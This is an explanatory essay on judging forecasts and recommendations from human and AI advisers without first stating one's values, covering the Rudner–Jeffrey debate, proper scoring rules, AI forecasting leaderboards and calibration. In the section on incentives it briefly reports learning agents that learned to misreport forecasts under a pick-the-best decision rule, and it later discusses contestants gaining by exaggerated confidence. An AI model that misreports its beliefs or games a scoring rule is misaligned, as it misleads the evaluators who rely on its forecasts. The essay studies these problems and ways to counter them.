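# Evaluating AI Advice Without First Writing Down What Outcomes the Evaluator Values

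## What it means to judge advice without stating values

Evaluating advice means judging how good an adviser's forecasts or recommendations are. The adviser may be a person, such as a physician or an economist, or an AI system, such as a language model. The evaluator is the person or body that judges the advice and may act on it. A method of evaluation is value-neutral if the evaluator can apply it without stating which outcomes are better. For instance, a weather service can compare its rain forecasts with the rain that fell without deciding whether rain is good. Statisticians, economists and decision theorists have developed several such methods. It is less clear how much these methods can evaluate before the evaluator has to state which outcomes it prefers.

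Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, lists three components of decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Outcomes are the possible consequences of a decision. Probabilities express how strongly the decision-maker believes that each outcome will occur. Utilities are numbers that express how much the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another, and a utility function assigns one to every outcome. Under the standard rule, the decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding up the results. Utilities are personal, and decision theory does not settle which ones anybody ought to have.

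Take an evaluator with two plans to choose between. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.5, plan B succeeds with probability 0.25, and the evaluator wants success. Write u(S) for the utility of success and u(F) for the utility of failure. The expected utility of A then exceeds that of B by

(0.5 − 0.25) × (u(S) − u(F)) = 0.25 × (u(S) − u(F)).

Plan A's advantage in expected utility, 0.25 × (u(S) − u(F)), is positive whenever success is better than failure, so the evaluator need not say how much better. An evaluator who wanted the plans to fail could accept the same probabilities and would pick B. Suppose plan A also costs more than plan B, by an amount worth c in utility. Preferring success is then not enough to choose between the plans, because the evaluator also has to know whether 0.25 × (u(S) − u(F)) is larger than c.

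### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and recommendations

The simplest forecast gives a probability for an event that the evaluator's choice does not affect, as in "it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.3". A conditional forecast gives a probability for an outcome if the evaluator takes a certain action, as in "if you adopt plan A, it will succeed with probability 0.5". A recommendation names an action, as in "adopt plan A".

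Plain forecasts are the easiest to check because the event either happens or does not. The evaluator can apply a proper scoring rule, a score under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Conditional forecasts are harder to check. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the actions that the evaluator does not select, because forecasts about them become counterfactual and can never be compared with a result. For example, an evaluator who adopts plan A never learns whether plan B would have worked.

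Conditional forecasts still leave the evaluator's preferences out of the advice. In a decision market, which is a betting market designed to guide a choice, traders forecast the results of each action separately, and a decision rule then uses the forecasts to choose an action. The simplest rule picks the action with the best forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) compares this arrangement with asking a single expert for a recommendation. A recommendation already reflects someone's preferences when the evaluator receives it. "Adopt plan A" is good advice for a person who wants success but bad advice for a person who wants failure, so recommendations are hard to score without assuming what the person wants.

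A recommendation also carries less information. If an adviser wants success and says "adopt plan A", the evaluator can infer that the adviser thinks A is at least as likely to succeed as B, but cannot recover the figures 0.5 and 0.25. If the adviser's aims are unknown, the evaluator cannot infer even that, because choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, and an onlooker sees only the choice. In Winsberg's example, a person who picks Rice Krispies over Corn Flakes may prefer the taste, or may think there was a spider in the Corn Flakes.

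Human advisers often have a stake in what the evaluator does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes an expert in one division of a company who misreports the demand for certain products so that research money flows to her division. For a trained model, "incentive" means whatever its reward or selection favours. When developers train a language model on human ratings, its weights shift to make outputs the raters like more likely, as Dung explains in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. These incentives can matter even if the model has no wish to deceive. In some simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), learning agents under a pick-the-best rule learned to misreport in ways like those theorists had predicted for rational forecasters.

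### Reasons for leaving values out

Utility functions are hard to write down. Winsberg imagines a pedestrian who sees a truck coming and asks an expert in truck kinematics whether it is safe to cross. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the harm of a collision against the benefit of reaching the other side. The pedestrian might say "err on the side of my safety", but that doesn't help the expert much unless the pedestrian also says how far to err. Real advice is harder still, because people also differ over how much less a benefit is worth when it comes later, and one person may care a good deal about the difference between one year and ten but not at all about the difference between ten years and eleven.

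Winsberg concludes that, in practice, neither the expert nor the person being advised can fully convey their values to the other. This is persuasive as a claim about complete utility functions, but his own example suggests that partial statements can still be useful. If the expert values the pedestrian's life at 1,234 times the benefit of crossing and the pedestrian values it at 1,269 times, the pedestrian cannot work out exactly what advice their own figure would have produced, but can probably trust the expert's advice anyway. With plans A and B, a preference for success over failure was enough.

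A second reason is that advice often has several users who want different things. Winsberg cites the philosopher Kevin Elliott's observation that scientists studying Lyme disease seem to give more weight to the side effects of antibiotics than to relief for people with alleged long-term symptoms. Many of those patients would try almost anything. Anyone who judges whether the treatment is "worth it" has to favor one group's priorities, but both groups can use a figure for how often it works.

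The adviser may also know more than its judge. The pedestrian cannot check the expert's kinematics. Dung describes the same situation in AI research, where Burns and colleagues used feedback from a less capable language model, such as GPT-2, to train a more capable one, such as GPT-4. Under some conditions, the stronger model outperformed the weaker one. Burns and colleagues were interested in future systems more capable than the people supervising them. Such a supervisor may be unable to follow the adviser's reasoning but still able to see whether the predicted event happened.

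### Rudner and Jeffrey on dividing the labour

This suggests a division of labour in which the adviser supplies probabilities and the evaluator supplies values. Philosophers of science argued over that division in the 1950s, with scientists as the advisers.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, denied that scientists could leave value judgments to others. He argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". For example, we demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner found the same decision in ordinary statistics, where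 a researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level instead of the 1 per cent level accepts a larger risk of error.

A little algebra shows what Rudner had in mind. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, let c₁ be the cost of relying on it when it is false, and let c₂ be the cost of refusing to rely on it when it is true. Relying on it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × c₁ is less than p × c₂, that is, when

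p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If relying on a falsehood is 99 times worse than the other error, the threshold is 0.99. Evidence helps estimate p, but it can't determine c₁ or c₂.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that acceptance requires values but concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He assumed that a rational agent maximises expected utility, that utilities attach to the results of actions, and that one hypothesis can bear on many different actions. For example, a physician deciding whether to inoculate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey both need to know whether a certain lot of polio vaccine is free from active virus. The evidence might justify injecting the monkey but not the child, so nobody can assign a utility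 to "accepting the hypothesis" until they know which injection is at issue. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would give the veterinarian the wrong answer. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the hypothesis is true, the physician and the veterinarian can each apply their own utilities.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgments. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and said those difficulties might be fatal. His proposal presupposed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses, would be very hard to put into practice,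 and looked nothing like actual science, whose textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* presents Jeffrey as trying to save value-neutrality for fundamental research. Winsberg denies that Jeffrey thought scientists could be value-free, and Jeffrey's list of difficulties somewhat supports Winsberg's reading.

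Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, point out that the regress arises only if the adviser can be unsure what probability the evidence supports. Real reasoners plausibly are unsure of this, though an ideal reasoner never is. The regress is most serious when the evaluator must take the reported number on trust. If outcomes arrive regularly and someone scores the forecasts against them, the adviser can report 0.5 without claiming that this number is established, and the scores will eventually show whether such numbers were reliable.

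### Four places where preferences enter

Rudner's argument is about how to weigh errors. Jeffrey proposed moving that weighing to the choice of action, where the evaluator can do it. Later critics looked at what happens before anyone reports a probability, and found preferences in which questions are asked and how outcomes are described.

Someone has to decide which plans are worth comparing. An adviser who gives flawless probabilities for plans A and B but never mentions plan C may still have steered the decision. In a talk abstract for the Australasian Association of Philosophy's 2026 conference, the speakers argue against Jeffrey that scientists who advise governments select the actions, states of the world and outcomes worth considering, and that governments even need their help to arrive at utility numbers. Their main case is the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.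 In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele likewise concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for policy advisers, partly on the ground that their contribution is much less straightforward than reporting on a hypothesis.

The choice of questions can also alter the probabilities. Parker and Winsberg start from an ideal in which a scientist calculates the probability of a hypothesis from new evidence and everything the scientist already knows. This is usually infeasible for a river or the atmosphere, so scientists leave out some of their background knowledge and replace other parts with a workable computer model. The model's builders will have made it most accurate for the quantities they cared about most, such as local rainfall, and less accurate for others, such as wind speeds high above the ground. With the same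 knowledge but different priorities, they would have built a different model and obtained somewhat different probabilities. Parker and Winsberg do not think this leads directly to wishful thinking, because the modellers want accuracy about certain quantities, not a certain answer. An evaluator should still hesitate to infer that an adviser with a good record on rainfall is also reliable about wind.

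An evaluator can weigh only the differences between outcomes that their description preserves. "Success" for plan A might mean that a project finishes on time, or that it finishes on time with nobody hurt, and the figure of 0.5 cannot be right for both unless nobody is ever hurt when the project finishes on time. Winsberg discusses a health economics model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. Because the model sorts drinkers into five wealth groups rather than ten, readers cannot see whether the policy moved money from the poorest tenth to the tenth just above it. Some descriptions also contain an evaluation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the phrase "dangerous technology". Dung finds the same mixture of description and evaluation in research on language models, where a claim that training made a model more "helpful" or "harmless" depends on what should count as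 helpful or harmless. Researchers commonly let paid raters decide this and then report the result as a plain empirical finding.

Researchers need to weigh the consequences of possible errors long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers after two years. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and arrived at different cancer rates. Calling doubtful spots benign makes dioxin look safer and can lead to weak regulation, while calling them malignant can lead to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Test scores for AI models raise a similar problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*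 (2025) discusses a challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes and scored poorly. Wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could make policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could waste public money on algorithms that fail the people they should help.

A follower of Jeffrey can answer that the scientist should state how the doubtful rat slides were classified and compute the probability that dioxin causes cancer given that policy, which would remove the policy's bias. Douglas replies that this requires error rates that scientists often lack. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for some rare cancers, though nobody knows by how much. The disagreement is partly about how well scientists know their instruments, which varies from field to field. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*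 takes roughly this position, holding that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where choices of method add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and where users are unlikely to misunderstand the report. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* objects on different grounds that, if working scientists had to consider social consequences, they would have to frame social decisions and assess their full range of effects, which should not be their job.

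An adviser that cannot avoid a value judgment can sometimes state it as a condition, such as "if 'success' means finishing on time, plan A succeeds with probability 0.5." Dung recommends this for important assumptions that are hard to settle, but warns that spelling out every assumption would make a report unmanageable and that choosing which alternatives to mention also requires a value judgment. A conditional report leaves the choice of action to the evaluator. Two evaluators who accept the same definition of success and the same probabilities, 0.5 for plan A and 0.25 for the alternative, can still disagree about whether plan A's better odds justify its extra cost.

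## Proper scoring rules and forecasting records

Two evaluators who weigh harms differently can still use the same probabilities if the adviser reports them honestly and knows something about the matter. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, which the evaluator can calculate without deciding whether the outcome was welcome. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace the best-known rules to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted to encourage honest forecasts and compare forecasters' accuracy.

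An adviser believes that an event has probability p and reports the probability y. The outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule R(y, x) scores the report, and higher scores are better. The rule is proper if, whatever the value of p, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, y = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

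### Why honesty pays

The Brier score is (y − x)², and lower is better. Suppose the adviser believes that rain has probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If it reports 0.9, its expected score is

0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

The exaggeration saves a little when it rains and costs a lot when it stays dry. For any belief and any report, the expected score is

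p(1 − p) + (y − p)².

If an adviser believes an event has probability p and reports y, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (y − p)², where lower is better. The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when the report is honest, so the Brier score is strictly proper. But the penalty for a small lie is small. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, and an adviser with a stake in the evaluator's decision might gladly accept that.

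Some natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty is the plain gap between report and outcome, without squaring, the same adviser expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − y) + 0.3y = 0.7 − 0.4y for reporting y, which is smallest at y = 1. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, is the same whether the adviser reports 0.51 or 0.99. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found several studies of language models that reported accuracy, and recommend it only as a sanity check, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

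The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, an adviser who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 0.7 and −0.76 from reporting 0.9. Unlike the Brier score, the log score has no lower bound, and an adviser who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

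Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery more generally in 2007, described how to build every proper rule, apart from some technical exceptions. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest adviser who believes p. The rule is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that its curve never dips below any of its tangent lines, and

R(y, x) = G(y) + G′(y)(x − y),

where G′(y) is the slope of the curve at y. To see why, take the expected score of an adviser who believes p but reports y. Averaging over the outcomes replaces x with p and gives G(y) + G′(y)(p − y). This is the height, at p, of the tangent drawn at y. Since the curve never lies below the tangent, the adviser cannot do better than G(p), which it would get by being honest. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches the curve at a single point, and every lie costs something.

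The Brier score, reversed so that higher is better, is 1 − (y − x)², and its convex function is G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). For the log score, G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Every convex function gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many proper rules. They penalise errors differently, and two of them can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

These results assume that the report does not change the chance of the event. They also concern one adviser's incentives on one question, and do not measure how much the adviser knows. An ignorant adviser who honestly reports 0.5 on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 on each. To learn whether an adviser is worth listening to, the evaluator needs a record of many scored forecasts, preferably alongside other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

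### How AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a public ranking of AI forecasters, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Every two weeks, the institute releases questions whose answers nobody yet knows, and developers have 24 hours to submit probabilities. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already bet on or estimated the answer. The institute generates the other half, the "dataset questions", from regularly updated statistics, for example by asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent by a certain date. It scores the forecasts as the answers become known.

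Superforecasters, people with consistently strong results in earlier forecasting tournaments, set the human standard. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that they had a Brier score of 0.096 in the 2024 round, while the general public scored about 0.121. The best language models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on market questions and 0.136 when they could not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a straight-line projection by the benchmark's organisers that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

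The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether the superforecasters were more accurate than each leading system. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05. These tests don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI system to do so.

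ForecastBench now publishes an index equal to 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), after an adjustment for difficulty. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50 per cent would score 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Even the best people and machines are far from perfect. Harford points out that a forecaster would also get 68.9 by calling each event on a list 68.9 per cent likely and seeing all of them happen.

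Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems of 2026 were competing with human forecasts from July 2024. The two groups answered different questions, and the institute concedes that the statistical adjustment used to compare them grows less reliable with time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, although research from an earlier tournament shows that teams do better than individuals. This is a good reason to doubt that AI matches superforecasters at their best, but it matters less to an evaluator whose alternative to the AI is one person's single estimate.

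Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Superforecasters had beaten the market, partly by keeping their forecast at 100 per cent before the September 2025 cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. This is thin evidence, because the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered few decisions, and because anyone who rounds up to 100 per cent gets a perfect score whenever the likely outcome happens.

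A second series of contests uses fresh human forecasts. In *FutureEval*, the forecasting platform Metaculus pits developers' bots against each other and against professional forecasters it selects by hand. The spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not get a bot onto the team, and then compared the two teams' combined forecasts.

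*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) followed in December. In the table, zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative number means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
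| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No (one-sided p = 0.247) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (two-sided p = 0.935) |

In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads in these contests as evidence in favour of human forecasters. The newer seasons remove most of that support. They also show that distinguishing two good forecasters takes a lot of data. The 95 per cent interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points either side of the average. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take roughly 99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 shared questions.

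The near-tie holds only for the best bots. When Metaculus combined all 274 of the summer's bots into one team, the team scored −12.08. Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build AI forecasting agents, reports that such agents held five of the top ten places in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026. So on questions that resolve within months, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people.

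### Copying the market price

A proper scoring rule rewards a good probability wherever it came from. An adviser who trusts a betting market and repeats its price is being honest and will usually score well, even though the evaluator could have looked up the price without the adviser.

On ForecastBench, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by handing that price back unchanged. On market questions ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price on the due date, then adds back an average (0.0769 in August 2026) before converting the result to the index. The older price that forecasters see is slightly less accurate, by 0.0076. A copier would therefore score

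100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) ≈ 70.93.

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or less on market questions. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than the copier, and Cassi scored 5.67 points higher than the copier.

Dominus also ran significance tests on 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. After he corrected for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The article describes this as losing to the price they were shown, which slightly overstates the result because the tests use ForecastBench's adjusted scores. Zero on that scale represents the due-date price, which is more recent than the displayed price, so even a forecaster who copied the displayed price exactly would tend to do worse than zero.

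Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus thinks the uncorrected figures are fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters but is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

It is harder to tell which forecasters actually copy the market price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, but a forecaster could also land near the market price by doing the same research as the traders. Human forecasters saw the prices too, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36 per cent seemed about right. The clearest evidence comes from ForecastBench's own baseline models. The organisers run them on the same questions with and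 without the price. The models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50 per cent to every question, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

This matters most for questions that have no market, which must include nearly all decisions inside a company or a family. A record built while the adviser could see market prices gives little evidence of how well the adviser will do without them. An evaluator can hide other people's forecasts, as Metaculus did, but only if they are not already public. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving everyone the crowd's forecast and measuring how much each forecaster improves on it. ForecastBench's scores for market questions already come close to this, and Dominus asks only that the organisers show the copier's score on the chart.

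### Easy questions and leaked answers

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for an event with a 5 per cent chance, so a low average may only mean that the questions were easy. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about such rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and so ranks higher with an average of about 0.1. An evaluator who mainly fears rare disasters would still want the first forecaster.

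ForecastBench's index adjusts for question difficulty, but readers still cannot compare its scores across dates. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. The score fell because the pool of questions had become harder for the market, which raised the average that goes into the index.

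Someone also chooses which questions forecasters answer. Users of the prediction market Polymarket favour sports and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold, a similar site, has many personal questions, such as whether the author will go to the gym today. In ForecastBench's question bank, 3,353 of 6,402 questions fall under security and defence, according to a count by Karger and colleagues that Paleka and colleagues reprint to show the imbalance. Nearly all of these questions are built from one database of armed conflict. The organisers reduce the imbalance by drawing equally from each source for a question set, but the templates remain repetitive. Good Judgment prefers to collect questions from people with decisions to make, which brings the test closer to how forecasts are used but also makes it reflect those people's views of what matters.

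A forecaster free to choose its questions can answer only the easy ones. ForecastBench requires an answer to every question and fills in a default where one is missing. Metaculus ranks bots by total score, so that a bot with a good average on a few questions does not finish ahead of one that answered nearly all of them.

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so developers often test their systems on past events instead, while trying to keep later information out. In this method, called backtesting, the answers can leak in several ways, including through the test itself. Suppose a developer in 2025 asks a model to imagine that it is 2021 and say whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If the model knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and assumes that the question already has a settled answer, it can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until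 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test, and at least 10 per cent in another, gave away their answers this way.

Search engines can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the results were about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Developers' stated cutoff dates for training data are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about later events, but when the researchers' prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi that month. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*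 (2026) adds that cleaning the test data cannot help once a model's weights contain the answers.

ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid these leaks by using only questions about future events. The *Financial Times* test was a backtest, although it included controls on the information available to the model.

Errors in recording outcomes also distort incentives. Suppose the scorers record the wrong outcome with probability e. An adviser who believes an event has probability p should then expect the scorers to record that it happened with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Under a strictly proper rule, reporting that number maximises the adviser's expected score. With p = 0.99 and e = 0.03, the best report is about 0.96. The adviser moves its forecast towards 0.5 because it is predicting what the scorers will record. Error rates of this size are realistic. In earlier work with automatically generated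 questions, Paleka and other researchers found that 1 to 5 per cent of the automatically determined answers were wrong.

### Contests that reward exaggeration

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty when each forecaster's reward is its own score, but many contests reward only the winner. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has probability 0.6, and the one with the best Brier score on this event wins a prize. If all ten are honest, they tie and each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one of them reports 1 instead, it wins outright whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, even though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40.

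Some contestants choose the forecasts most likely to win, even if they don't believe them. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, who modeled what the other contestants would submit and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Asking many questions makes luck less important only if the questions are fairly independent. In September 2024, a forecaster answering many questions about American politics in 2025 could gain by treating one result of the coming presidential election as certain. If the guess was right, the forecaster would do very well on every question that depended on the election, and an honest forecaster would have little chance of matching its score.

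An AI model can benefit from the same effect without following a strategy to win. If a developer tests a hundred models and keeps the one with the best score, that model is more likely than the others to have been overconfident in a direction that happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues could not say whether language models of the time were benefiting in this way, and doubted that those models were consistent enough to base all their forecasts on a single assumption. They advise testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that a single event, such as an election or a pandemic, does not determine the overall result.

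Another remedy is to change how the contest picks its winner. Witkowski and colleagues first prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With the rivals' reports fixed, a forecaster can make infinitely many reports, but there are only finitely many patterns of winning and losing across the outcomes, so some different reports must produce the same pattern. A forecaster who believes one of these reports loses nothing by submitting another of them.

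They therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters and a strictly proper rule R that stays between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (R(yᵢ, x) − the average score of the others).

Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has probability 0.6, and let R be 1 − (y − x)². If both report honestly, each wins half the time. If one reports 1 instead, its chance of winning becomes 0.58 when the event happens and 0.18 when it does not, which averages 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.42. Exaggerating now lowers its chance of winning by 8 percentage points.

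The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a contest the size of the summer FutureEval, with 274 bots, the best bot would win less than 1 per cent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues' second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty. This version guarantees honesty only if the forecasters believe the events are independent, which rules out cases like the presidential election. Neither version can use the log score, because that score has no lower limit.

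An evaluator who can afford it may prefer to drop the contest and pay each forecaster according to their own score. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is to train it on the average score instead of choosing whichever version scored highest once.

### Long-range advice

Much of the advice that people most want concerns distant events, but these records contain few forecasts of such events. FutureEval's questions resolve within months. ForecastBench's original design includes dataset questions with horizons of up to ten years, but the next horizon after one year is three years, which forecasts from the first round, in July 2024, will not reach until July 2027. Confirming a small lead on short-term questions would take about 830 resolved questions, and an evaluator cannot expect hundreds about the distant future.

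Evaluators have to extrapolate from short-range questions to long-range ones, and from familiar subjects to new ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as an open question whether skill on well-specified questions carries over to vaguer, more distant ones, such as when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Long-range advice is mostly conditional, since it concerns what will happen if the evaluator adopts a plan.

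Forecasters with good records have struggled to predict AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. This surprise alone proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with outcomes and found a consistent pattern. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. AI researchers came closer, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

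These misses are correlated, because anyone who misjudges the overall speed of progress will get many separate questions wrong. This is the main danger for long-range advice. One mistaken assumption about a trend can spoil every forecast that relies on it, and a good record on elections and interest rates would not reveal the mistake, though short-term forecasts about the trend itself can. Todd needed only eighteen months of results to see whose forecasts had been too slow, so an evaluator considering a twenty-year plan might ask what the adviser expects to happen by the end of the first year, and score that forecast.

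## Calibration tests and how they can be passed without knowledge or candour

A Brier score combines two qualities that an evaluator may want to examine separately. The first is calibration, or whether the events an adviser calls 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. The second is how well the adviser tells likely events from unlikely ones. Checking calibration requires only the forecasts and the outcomes. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, noted that experienced weather forecasters were on the whole well calibrated, and that people often treated calibration as a minimum requirement for forecasters.

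To measure it, the evaluator groups together the days that received the same forecast. Suppose the adviser makes T forecasts in all and uses the forecast d on n(d) days, and the event happens on a fraction r(d) of those days. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, defines the calibration error as

K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |r(d) − d|,

where the sum runs over every forecast the adviser used. This is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with often-used forecasts counting for more. A perfectly calibrated adviser has an error of 0.

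*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example with ten days of weather, five of them rainy. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, so a truthful adviser who knows this puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent after a rainy day and 20 per cent after a dry one. The paper compares this adviser with a vague one and an extreme one. The table adds a fourth, who says 50 per cent every day.

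| Adviser | Forecasts | Days with rain | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% on five days, 20% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Vague | 60% on five days, 40% on five | 3 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Constant | 50% on all ten days | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Extreme | 100% on five days, 0% on five | 4 of 5, 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

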